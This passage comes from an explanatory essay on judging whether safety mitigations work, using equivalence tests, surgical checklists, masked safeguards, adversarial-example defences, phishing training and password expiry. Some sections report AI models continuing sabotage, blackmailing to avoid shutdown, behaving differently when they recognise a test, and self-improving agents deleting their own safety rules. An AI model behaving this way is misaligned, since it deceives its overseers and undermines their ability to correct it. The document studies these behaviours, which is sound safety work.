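| Map-reduce, sycophancy | +0.2 | −1.5 to +2.1 | Inconclusive |

The two sycophancy results have almost the same estimate but different verdicts, because one interval extends just past the margin.

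Averaged over the four benchmarks, the multi-agent scaffold lowered safety scores by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from −1.37 to −0.28. That is equivalent within 2 points, but the average includes a fall of 7.55 points on the bias benchmark, offset by rises of 4.13 on truthfulness and 2.06 on sycophancy. It therefore doesn't show that the reviewing step makes no practical difference. The fall is also ambiguous, because the scaffold more often correctly replied that the answer was unknown on bias questions whose text leaves the answer open. The losses must have come from questions where the text settles the answer. Only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark were equivalent when Gringras tested them separately. Effects also differed between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

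The choice of margin also mattered, because both average results would have failed with a margin of 1 point. Gringras also notes that 2 points means something different at a safety rate of 98% than at 70%. The assistant in the running example has a harm rate of 2%, so a margin of 2 points would let that rate double.

The filter's team could estimate the filter's effect more precisely by sending the same prompts with the filter on and off. Gringras put the same questions to each model with and without a scaffold, so differences in difficulty between questions largely cancelled out. For ReAct, the resulting 90% interval was about half as wide as one calculated as if the two sets of answers were unrelated. Matching that precision with unrelated prompts would take nearly four times as many. The team's gain would depend on how often the same prompts produce failures both with and without the filter.

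### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is a harder case. This cheap mitigation seemed to save many lives, but then had no detectable effect in a much larger study. The operating team reads its 19 items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges.

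Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, Manila and New Delhi. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the change with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Both reductions were statistically significant. The study had no control hospitals, so other changes during the same months could have contributed.

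*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted checklists. It covered more than 215,000 operations, 28 times as many as the eight-city study. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.71% before adoption and 0.65% after. The odds of death were 0.91 times as high with the checklist, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

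The checklist, as Ontario's hospitals introduced it, did not repeat the success of the eight-city study, which had found that deaths fell by nearly half. At Ontario's death rate, the interval for deaths runs from a fall of about 0.14 percentage points to a rise of 0.02, which rules out a reduction of much more than a fifth. Many readers took the result to mean that the checklist doesn't work, but the interval doesn't support a conclusion that broad.

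Whether the effect was negligible depends on the margin, and the study did not set one. Suppose a health service would think the checklist worth its few minutes per operation if it saved one life in every 2,000 operations, a margin of 0.05 percentage points. The 90% interval, worked out from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 0.13 points to a rise of about 0.01. It rules out an increase in deaths as large as the margin, but not a benefit more than twice as large, so even with 215,000 operations the study was inconclusive by the standard of an equivalence test. The best estimate, a fall of 0.06 points, is slightly above the margin. At the rate of surgery in the study, a fall of that size would save about 250 lives a year in Ontario. Calling the checklist's effect on deaths negligible would require a margin equal to almost a fifth of all the deaths in the study.

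Lucian Leape, a leading researcher on patient safety, also defended the checklist, arguing in an editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), that many Ontario teams had probably not really used it. Hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but a nurse can tick boxes without the team stopping to talk, and three months is a short time to change how surgeons work. On this view, the study measured the effect of telling hospitals to adopt a checklist, which may be much smaller than the effect of using one.

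That distinction is fair, and it matters to a health ministry that can issue orders but cannot supervise every operation. But a defender can blame poor implementation for almost any null result, and this reply is convincing only if someone has recorded how the mitigation was used. *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality* (van Klei and colleagues, 2012) includes such records from a Dutch hospital. Compared with the period before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were less than half as high when staff had completed all of it, and no lower when they had completed only part. This fits Leape's explanation but probably exaggerates the benefit. Staff are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when patients are also more likely to die, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of that difference.

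Someone who already had good reason to think the checklist works could reasonably keep it after the Ontario study, because it takes little time or money to use. It would be just as reasonable to want proof from a better trial before imposing the checklist on another hundred hospitals.

### Small losses that add up

A non-inferiority test allows a loss, as long as it is smaller than the margin. One such loss is harmless, but a team that keeps removing mitigations can lose a little safety each time. Drug researchers call the same problem biocreep. A new drug slightly worse than the standard passes its trial and becomes the standard, the next drug is slightly worse again, and after several rounds doctors may be prescribing something little better than a placebo.

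Suppose the assistant also has ten smaller safeguards. Each costs $50,000 a year and lowers the harm rate by 0.2 points, which prevents $200,000 of damage, so all ten are worth keeping. The team tests removing each in turn, with 9,700 prompts per arm and a margin of 0.5 points, and always uses the most recent version of the assistant as the baseline. A removal that adds 0.2 points of harm passes this test a little over 40% of the time. If about four of the ten pass, the company saves $200,000 a year but suffers $800,000 of extra damage. The harm rate has risen by 0.8 points, well beyond the margin, even though each removal added less than 0.5 points. If the team also retests the safeguards whose removal failed the test, it will eventually remove most of them.

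Zhang and Yang give the same warning about their exclusion bounds, which do not limit how much smaller effects can slowly build up when a process runs many times. The loss from removing several mitigations may also exceed the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. If two filters block mostly the same prompts, removing either one lets few more prompts through, but removing both could let through many.

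It is less clear how often biocreep happens in medicine. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, simulated long sequences of drug trials and found that it was rare unless the comparison drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. That is only partly reassuring for a safety team. New drugs can be better or worse than the old ones, so gains can make up for losses. But removing a working safeguard seldom reduces harm, so most errors raise the harm rate.

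The remedy is to keep the assistant's original configuration, with all its safeguards, as a fixed baseline. The team sets one margin for the total loss it will accept and compares each proposed version with that baseline. In the example, the first two removals would together add 0.4 points, which is still inside the margin. A third would bring the total to 0.6 points, and the chance of passing would drop to about 2%. The team can still remove safeguards, but it has to choose which ones, because their combined loss must stay within the margin.

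This is easier with software than with drugs. Doctors often can't ethically give patients a placebo when an effective treatment exists, but an AI company can usually rerun an old configuration for the price of the computing. It should do so each time, using the same prompts and scoring method for both versions, rather than rely on a score saved years earlier. If an AI model judges which outputs are harmful, updating that model can change the results even when the assistant hasn't changed. When Zhang and Yang gave the same large pool of proposals to successive versions of the same judge, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while a newer version of Qwen was 0.33 more lenient than its predecessor. A more lenient judge could make an assistant that had lost several safeguards look as safe as the original.

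## Tests that cannot see what a mitigation does

In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018), Yeh and colleagues randomly assigned 23 people to jump from aircraft on the ground, wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack. The participants were on average 0.6 metres up. Nobody died or suffered a major injury, so the trial found no significant difference between the groups (P > 0.9). The passengers who were screened but not enrolled were at an average altitude of 9,146 metres, travelling at 800 km/h.

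The null result was correct for the people who jumped but did not apply to anyone jumping from an aircraft in flight. The trial was a joke, but according to The BMJ's *We jumped from planes without parachutes (and lived to tell the tale)* (2018), it was meant to illustrate the danger of interpreting trials out of context. When doctors already believe in a treatment, they often enrol only low-risk patients in a trial of it. An AI company might similarly agree to switch off its filter only for the customers it trusts most.

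The trial was tiny, but a larger one would have been no more informative. With 23,000 participants, neither group would have had any injuries, and the confidence interval would have been narrow enough to pass a strict equivalence test. A larger sample would have reduced random error, but the flaw was that a null result was almost certain whether or not parachutes work in flight. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1 at any sample size. If the input filter's test had the same flaw, the null result should leave the engineer's belief at 70% and the colleague's at 20%.

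A test cannot detect a benefit if it would give the same results whether or not the benefit exists. Drug regulators use the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) notes that when a drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug is ineffective or the trial could not have distinguished it from a placebo. Trials can lose this ability if patients don't have the disease, would have recovered anyway, or take another medicine that hides the drug's effect. Tests of AI safeguards can go wrong in similar ways.

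### Too little harm, or the wrong kind

A mitigation cannot reduce harm that never occurs in the test. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports no unprompted sabotage by four Claude models in simulated research jobs. This test cannot show whether a monitor designed to catch sabotage reduces it, because the harm rate would be zero with or without the monitor.

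AISI also ran a test in which harm was more common. It started each model partway through a sabotage attempt generated by a different model and checked whether the model being tested continued it. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%. With a harm rate of 7%, a monitor's developers would need about 630 trials per arm for 80% power to detect a halving. Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage, so even this test could not detect the monitor's effect on that model. AISI regards the evidence as less direct because models may never meet such a situation in real use. A team that raises the harm rate to make an effect measurable must therefore also argue that the mitigation would work the same way in ordinary conditions.

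When harm is rare, adding prompts to a test eventually helps, though the test may need millions. Adding more of the wrong kind of prompt doesn't help. Suppose the company built its filter to catch requests disguised in a cipher, which the assistant decodes and answers harmfully half the time. If 1% of the million risky requests a year are disguised and the filter catches them all, it prevents 5,000 harmful outputs, or $500,000 of damage. A test with only plain English prompts would miss this benefit whether it had 400 prompts or 4 million.

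Sampling real requests would help only a little, since 400 of them would include about four disguised ones. The team would do better to write disguised prompts and test them separately. With 20 prompts in each arm, it should see about 10 harmful outputs with the filter off and none with it on, a difference that is significant at P < 0.001. It can then multiply this effect of 50 percentage points by the 1% share of disguised requests to get the overall benefit of 0.5 percentage points.

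### Deterrence

Some mitigations work by discouraging people from trying to cause harm. The company's test can't measure this, because the safety team sends 400 prompts to each arm, however many attackers the filter discourages. Suppose the filter blocks nothing, but attackers believe it works, and without it they would send 1.1 million risky requests a year instead of 1 million. At a harm rate of 2%, the assistant would produce 22,000 harmful outputs a year without the filter and 20,000 with it. Preventing those 2,000 outputs is worth $200,000 a year, which is what the filter costs, but the test would be comparing two arms with the same 2% harm rate.

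To measure deterrence, the team has to count attempts. It could announce the filter in some countries earlier than in others and compare how many risky requests come from each group. Cartagena and Teixeira likewise counted attempts in their experiment with AI models. A fall in attempts can still exaggerate the benefit to the public, because attackers may move to another company's assistant. Deterrence may also fade once attackers discover that the filter blocks nothing. Governments have the same difficulty measuring how well airport security deters attacks, since nobody can count the attacks that people decided against.

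### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is in one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They asked each model whether transcripts came from a test, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers scored higher than its predecessors. AISI also found that, when prompted, all the models in its sabotage tests could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use.

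It is less clear how often models act on this ability. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress signs that it recognised a test. This sometimes made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that adding remarks about being tested to open-weight models' written reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on the models' answers.

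The two results may be compatible, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from real ones in their internal activity. Editing the written reasoning might not remove that distinction. The size and direction of the effect also seem to differ between models, so a team can't apply one standard correction to its results.

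Suppose an assistant's harm rate without a filter is 4% in real use, but it recognises half the test prompts as tests and refuses those. The measured rate without the filter would be 2%. If the filter halves the harm, its true benefit is 2 percentage points, but the measured benefit would be 1 point. Adding more prompts would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error. If the assistant recognised every prompt, the test would show no harm and no benefit. Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave worse in a simulation because its actions have no real consequences, in which case a test could overstate a mitigation's benefit.

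Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to stop it from behaving differently in tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outside testers usually lack that access. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The filter's team can more simply replay real user requests with the filter off, without letting the outputs reach anyone.

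### Safeguards that mask each other

Overlapping safeguards can each appear useless. Suppose the company replaces its filter with two stronger ones, A and B, which cost $200,000 a year each. Either filter alone blocks all 400 test prompts. The team could test four configurations:

| Filter A | Filter B | Harmful outputs in 400 prompts | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 | 0% |
| Off | On | 0 | 0% |
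| On | Off | 0 | 0% |
| Off | Off | 8 | 2% |

If the team removes one filter at a time from the full system, it never tests the system with both off. It finds that removing A has exactly zero effect, and so does removing B. Both findings are correct, and on these prompts the company could drop either filter without loss. (By the rule of three, the harm rate with one filter could still be as high as about 0.75%.) But these tests cannot justify dropping both filters, however many prompts they use. Dropping both would save $400,000 a year and let through 20,000 harmful outputs, which cost $2 million.

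Testing all four combinations, called a factorial test, shows how the filters interact. The interaction is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, here 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 percentage points. Filter A's benefit is zero while B is on and 2 points while B is off, so A's effect can't be given as a single number. A factorial test can also show that two mitigations work independently. The FDA gives the example of a trial in heart attack patients, in which aspirin and streptokinase had separate benefits that added up.

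The fourth configuration also helps the team work out whether A is worth its price as a backup. If B fails completely for a year, A prevents $2 million of damage. A therefore pays for itself if B has at least a 10% chance of failing each year and A would still work when B failed. A might also fail, because an attacker could use the same trick to get past both filters.

Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, tested all 16 combinations of four written safety rules for an AI agent. Some of the agent's notes contained another user's working login details, and the rules told it in different ways not to use them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of two rules was enough protection by itself. Deleting a rule while the others still protected the agent caused new harm in 1.6% of runs, compared with 42% when the deletion left it unprotected.

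The researchers then simulated an agent that improves its own instructions. In each round they proposed deleting one rule, and in the simplest version they accepted the deletion if the agent solved more tasks without it. Five of the six runs of this version ended with the agent unprotected, and four of those ended with no rules left. Across this version and two stricter ones, they accepted 32 deletions that left the agent protected at the time. Those rounds included 114 tasks designed to reveal harm, and none revealed any new harm.

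More data can make this problem worse. In a second environment, where the agent cleared out old computer records, So and colleagues accepted removing a safety check only if doing so significantly improved task success. One check lowered task success by about 15 percentage points. All six runs stayed protected with 20 tasks per round, but all six lost protection with 40, because the larger sample made the drop in task success easier to detect while the check's benefit still did not count in the decision.

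Losing backup rules can also matter after a change of model. With one set of instructions that had lost three rules, DeepSeek misused login details in 2.5% of runs, while the weaker Qwen3-30B did so in 57.5%. The researchers made most of the deletions themselves, so these experiments show how masking can happen but not how often it does in deployed systems. The largest effects also came from weak models that solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks.

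Masking is common in other complex systems. *Mapping Genetically Compensatory Pathways from Synthetic Lethal Interactions in Yeast* counts 9,376 pairs of yeast genes, known as of August 2007, where the cell survives losing either gene but dies if it loses both. AI models also contain backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied three primary components of a neural network and eight backups. Removing all eleven together changed the network's output by almost twice as much as the eleven separate removals would predict.

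A safeguard's position in a system can also hide how good it is. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) examined one stage of a layered filter against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an AI model reads. Almost everything that reached this stage from earlier layers was an attack, and the stage's verdict could change at most 152 decisions. Replacing it with a much stronger classifier therefore made little difference to the whole system.

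Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Two safeguards have four combinations, but the assistant's ten smaller safeguards from the previous section have 1,024. So and colleagues tried a check that requires fewer tests. Before accepting a deletion, they removed each remaining rule in turn and confirmed that the agent was still protected. All six runs with this check ended protected, and task success did not fall. In the second environment, the check also kept every run protected, but it did so by retaining rules that lowered task success by 35 percentage points. For the ten safeguards, the first removal would require testing nine extra configurations. The check would still miss harm that appears only when two of the remaining safeguards fail together.

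### When blindness is only an excuse

Defenders of a failed mitigation can always say that the test could not have detected its benefit, and parachutes are a popular comparison. In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, Smith and Pell (2003) searched for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They jokingly suggested that the most radical advocates of evidence-based medicine volunteer for one. Some doctors have since cited the paper to argue that a favourite treatment doesn't need a trial.

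Critics reply that very few treatments resemble parachutes. A parachute turns almost certain death into almost certain survival, so nobody needs statistics to see the benefit. Most medical treatments do much less, and when researchers ran trials of treatments that doctors had compared to parachutes, some turned out not to work. The input filter's effect is also much smaller than a parachute's, since at best it lowers the rate of harm from 2% to zero. Defenders can also cite the 2018 trial, in which people jumped from a parked aircraft, to claim that any disappointing test was run where there was no harm to prevent.

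That claim can be plausible and still not rescue the filter. Suppose the team plans a larger test with 90% power to detect a halving of the harm rate, but the engineer says beforehand that there is a 25% chance the test is blind. If the filter works, the probability of a null result is

0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.31.

If the filter does nothing, the probability of a null result is 0.95, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.33. If the filter does work, a null result means there is a 76% chance that the test could not detect its effect, which is why that excuse sounds so convincing to someone who already believes in the filter. But the null result should still lower the engineer's belief that the filter works from 70% to 43%.

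Psychologists have tested the objection that a study missed a real effect because it was poorly designed. *Many Labs 5* (2020) began with ten replication studies whose designs had worried the original researchers. Charles Ebersole and colleagues revised the designs, had experts review them before collecting new data, and ran the old and new versions in several laboratories. If poor designs had hidden real effects, the new versions should have produced larger ones. The median effect was 0.05 with the revised designs and 0.04 with the old ones, on a correlation scale where 0 means no relationship. The original studies had reported a median of 0.37. These results show that reasonable-sounding objections from experts can fail when tested, though ten psychology experiments can't show how often such objections are wrong in AI safety.

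Defenders of a mitigation should therefore say in advance which test would show its benefit and what result would count against it. The engineer might predict that among 20 disguised prompts per arm, about 10 will produce harmful outputs without the filter and none with it. An objection first raised after a null result can still be fair, as long as the engineer makes the prediction before the next test. Suppose that test has 90% power and the engineer has agreed that it isn't blind. The engineer could not then blame a second null result on a blind test, and that result would lower their belief in the filter's benefit from 43% to about 7%.

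The team can also check whether its test is able to detect an effect. The FDA recommends trials with three arms, which compare the new drug with both a placebo and a drug already known to work. If the known drug also fails to beat the placebo, the trial probably could not detect a working drug. A safety team could add an arm with a filter that is known to stop this kind of harm. With only 400 prompts per arm, however, even a perfect filter would fail this check about one time in five. The known filter also has to work in the same way as the mitigation being tested, because a filter that blocks plain English prompts can't show whether the test would detect deterrence.

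Sometimes the defender is right that no feasible test would show the benefit. The null result is then no reason for anyone to change their estimate. The sceptical colleague's 20% and the engineer's 70% still rest on the reasons they had before the test.

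## Defences that passed their first tests and were later shown not to work

The sceptical colleague could base the 20% on a published record of defences that passed their developers' tests and then failed harder tests by other people. The best-documented cases involve image classifiers, models that assign a label such as "dog" to a picture. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for people to notice can make a classifier assign the wrong label. They call a picture changed in this way an adversarial example, and they have proposed many defences against such examples.

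### Defences that weakened the test

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The developers had argued that each defence would hold against an attacker with full access to the classifier. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the nine completely and one partly. With any one of those six as its only defence, a classifier correctly labelled at most 9% of the pictures altered to fool it.

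All seven defences had the same flaw. The usual test searches for a harmful alteration to a picture in small steps, guided by the classifier's gradient, which measures how each small change to the picture would affect the output. These defences made the gradient missing, random or useless, so the search failed and the classifier looked hard to fool. The harmful alterations still existed, and a better search found them.

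One of the two unbroken defences was adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. It gave 47% accuracy under attack, consistent with what its developers had reported. They had also run every check for misleading gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend. One of these, like the extra arm with a known working filter, checks the test rather than the defence. It lets the search change the picture without limit, so the search should succeed every time, and if it doesn't, the test is faulty.

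Other researchers soon began to treat passing these checks as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checks don't cover every way a defence can hide the gradient, so passing them proves little.

Developers also began to use adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. Almost none used them in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen recent defences and broke them all, although developers had already tested most of them with adaptive attacks. Under the new attacks, most of the defended classifiers were no more accurate than a baseline model, and some combinations of a new defence with adversarial training did worse than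 adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technical tools. Developers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. All but one of the development teams acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the other didn't reply. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about twelve defences for language models.

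A passed test is evidence for a defence only if a useless defence would probably have failed it. If a working filter passes a test 95% of the time and a useless one passes it 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. An engineer who was 70% confident that the filter works should then be only 71% confident after a pass. If a useless filter passed only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 9.5 and the engineer's confidence should rise to 96%. Nobody can measure these pass rates exactly, but useless image defences evidently passed their early tests often.

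### Which defences get tested

Attacks in the two studies at least partly broke 20 of the 22 defences. A defender of the filter might reply that, because a failed attack makes a weak paper, researchers choose defences they expect to break.

That objection barely applies to Athalye and colleagues, who took every paper at the conference that met their criteria. They left out only three defences, two with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed to work only against attackers without access to the classifier's internals. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen by hand, so they could more easily have favoured defences that looked weak. But they reported every evaluation they had planned, and when they expected two defences to fail in the same way they examined only one, which would tend to lower the number of failures. The numbers are also small. Even if the thirteen were a random sample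 of published defences, thirteen failures would be compatible with a survival rate of up to about 21%.

Another kind of selection happens before anyone tries to break a defence. Developers publish ideas that did well in their own tests, and reviewers prefer impressive results. Some results are impressive because the test was weak, and these will be more common among published defences than in a random set of ideas. The record is therefore most relevant to a defence that will face people trying to get past it and is supported mainly by a good score on its developers' own test. The team could use the record to set a starting probability for a filter of that kind, but it has little bearing on a machine guard or any other mitigation against accidents.

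### Choosing a model by its test scores

An AI company can create the same selection problem in its own testing. Suppose it trains 20 versions of the assistant, tests each on 400 prompts and releases the one with the fewest harmful outputs. If every version has a true harm rate of 2%, each should produce about 8 harmful outputs. But there is an 87% chance that at least one will produce 4 or fewer, so the company would probably release a version whose measured harm rate was, by chance, at most half its true rate.

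A low score is good evidence when the team has tested only one version. A result of 4 or fewer is about 6.5 times as probable at a true rate of 1% as at 2%, and it would raise a 70% belief in the lower rate to 94%. If all 20 versions have the same true rate, a best score of 4 or fewer is only 1.15 times as probable at 1% as at 2%, and it would raise the 70% belief to 73%.

Choosing the version with the highest score still makes sense if the versions really differ, because that version is likely to be better than average, though usually by less than its score indicates. The team can correct for this by testing the chosen version on prompts that played no part in the choice. If it does badly and the team picks another, those prompts have influenced the choice, so the team needs new ones.

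Testing a model on new prompts that resemble its training prompts can't show whether it has learned to behave well only on prompts of that kind. Anthropic faced this problem after finding that AI models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on new dilemmas that resembled the test. About 10,000 examples of acceptable behaviour lowered its rate of misconduct, averaged over three tests, from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

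Training on cases like the test cut misconduct in the test from 22% to 1%, a fall that would be statistically significant in any test of a reasonable size, but it did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the test worse at revealing misconduct while hardly improving the model's behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

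Kutasov and colleagues had more success training on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. This training matched the improvement on the original test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on an older version of the audits. Because these conversations looked so different from the test, the improved test score was better evidence of a general change. The researchers still think it makes sense to train directly on test-like cases when the problem is narrow, such as a specific jailbreak.

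### Phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Most early studies found that these lessons helped, but many of those studies used volunteers in a laboratory or tracked click rates over time without an untrained group for comparison.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, with eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails in 2023. The organisation assigned each employee to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked. Averaged over the ten emails, just under 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups, a difference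 of 1.7 percentage points. After adjustment for the choice of email and other factors, the odds of clicking with training were 0.905 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950).

The trial detected an effect, and the interval rules out a reduction in the odds of much more than 14%. The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

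Whether 1.7 points is small depends on how harm grows with the number of clicks. The input filter's estimated benefit is only 0.5 points, but it would easily cover the filter's cost because every prevented output saves money. With phishing, a single click may be enough to let an attacker in. If an attacker emails 20 employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95% without training and 92% with it. If an organisation's losses rose with every click, it might reasonably pay for training that reduced clicks by an eighth.

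Defenders of phishing training could say, as Leape did of Ontario's surgical checklists, that people hardly used it, and the trial's records support this. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. But an employer deciding whether to buy the training needs to know how it affects staff who close the page within seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who received one and didn't finish it, but they had chosen to complete it and may have been more careful to begin with. Among people who received static web pages, those who completed more lessons were more likely to click later. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, had already found that the usual kind of training was ineffective and could even backfire.

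The employees also had to take a security course every year, and the time since they had taken it had no detectable effect on whether they clicked. Each additional 30 days multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.998, with an interval from 0.996 to 1.000, which is precise enough to rule out any appreciable loss of protection over the year. Ho and colleagues infer that the course gave little protection in the first place, because earlier studies had found that the benefits of such courses fade within months. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because the trial had no untrained group and a benefit that lasted all year would have produced the same result.

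The trial also measured only clicks. Training might help staff report suspicious emails faster, or stop them from entering a password after clicking. Ho and colleagues still conclude that organisations would probably benefit more from spending on technical measures, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website.

### Forced password changes

Many organisations used to make everyone change their password every few months, so that a thief who had the old one would lose access. The practice had been standard for more than 25 years when Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) published *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, which they believed was the first large-scale measurement of whether it worked. They studied 7,752 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to change their passwords every three months.

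People often replace a password with a slightly altered version of it. Starting from an old password, researchers could work out a later one for 41% of accounts if they could check guesses on their own computer without a limit on guesses. This took less than three seconds per account on average. On a system that locks an account after a few wrong guesses, they would get into 17% of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average.

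The forced change therefore kept this particular attacker out of 59% of accounts in the easier case and 83% in the harder one. Zhang and colleagues note that their method was not exhaustive, so a better one would break into more accounts. But they could study only those of the 10,374 accounts in which they had already cracked a password, and the owners of the rest may have been more careful. If the attack had failed on all of the rest, the 41% would drop to about 31%. The forced change would have stopped any thief who tried only the old password, but it would have made no difference to one who did all the damage on the first day.

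Forced password changes also had drawbacks that nobody had measured properly. Earlier studies reported that people wrote their passwords down or chose very simple ones. Zhang and colleagues couldn't check whether forced changes led to weaker passwords, because they had no comparable data from a system that didn't require changes. They concluded that it might be appropriate to abandon forced changes, perhaps in exchange for requiring stronger passwords.

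In 2019, Microsoft dropped forced password changes from its recommended Windows settings. It had previously advised a change every 60 days. Microsoft's *Security baseline (DRAFT) for Windows 10 v1903 and Windows Server v1903* calls the practice "an ancient and obsolete mitigation of very low value". If nobody has stolen a password, changing it achieves nothing, and if an organisation knows of a theft, it should act at once rather than wait up to 60 days. Some readers objected that a password stolen a year earlier would now still work. They wanted organisations to adopt multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, before forced changes were dropped. Microsoft also recommended multi-factor authentication, but its recommended settings couldn't enforce it. The objection is fair for thefts that nobody notices, and Microsoft argued only that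 forced changes add little protection against them.

The US standards agency NIST had advised against forced periodic password changes since 2017, and its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) now prohibit them. Organisations must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised a password, which is the part of the old practice with the clearest benefit. The routine changes had led people to add a digit to their password every three months.

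### Three ways of not working

"Doesn't work" means something different for each of these measures. Most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined had no effect against a capable attacker. Phishing training has an effect, but it is too small to matter to most employers. Forced password changes help mainly against careless attackers, such as a thief who doesn't try a few variations of the old password.

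Each verdict also needs its own kind of evidence. To conclude that a defence has no effect, a team has to compare it with an undefended system under the hardest test it can devise. To conclude that the effect is too small to matter, the team has to set a margin for what counts as too small, as an equivalence test requires. To find out whether a defence stops only careless opponents, the team has to test it against careless and determined ones separately, because a combined figure depends on the mix of the two.

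A defence that stops only careless opponents can still be worth its cost. If the input filter halved the harm rate from 2% to 1% for careless people, who give up when a dangerous request fails, but did nothing against people who work at getting past it, it would prevent one harmful output for every 100 requests from the careless group. Assuming each harmful output does $100 of damage, the filter must prevent 2,000 a year to repay its $200,000 cost, so it breaks even if a fifth of the million risky requests come from careless people. But if the few determined attackers cause most of the damage, as they might when the danger is a biological weapon, the filter could prevent very little of the damage even if it stopped most harmful requests.

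Defenders can also argue that a breakable defence still makes attacks harder. The 2018 and 2020 studies don't refute this, because they assumed expert attackers with full access to the model, and few real attackers have either the expertise or the access. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) treats as an open question whether defences that fail against such attackers still protect against people who can't see inside the model. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they defeated may have merit, though a developer would need a strong adaptive test to show it.

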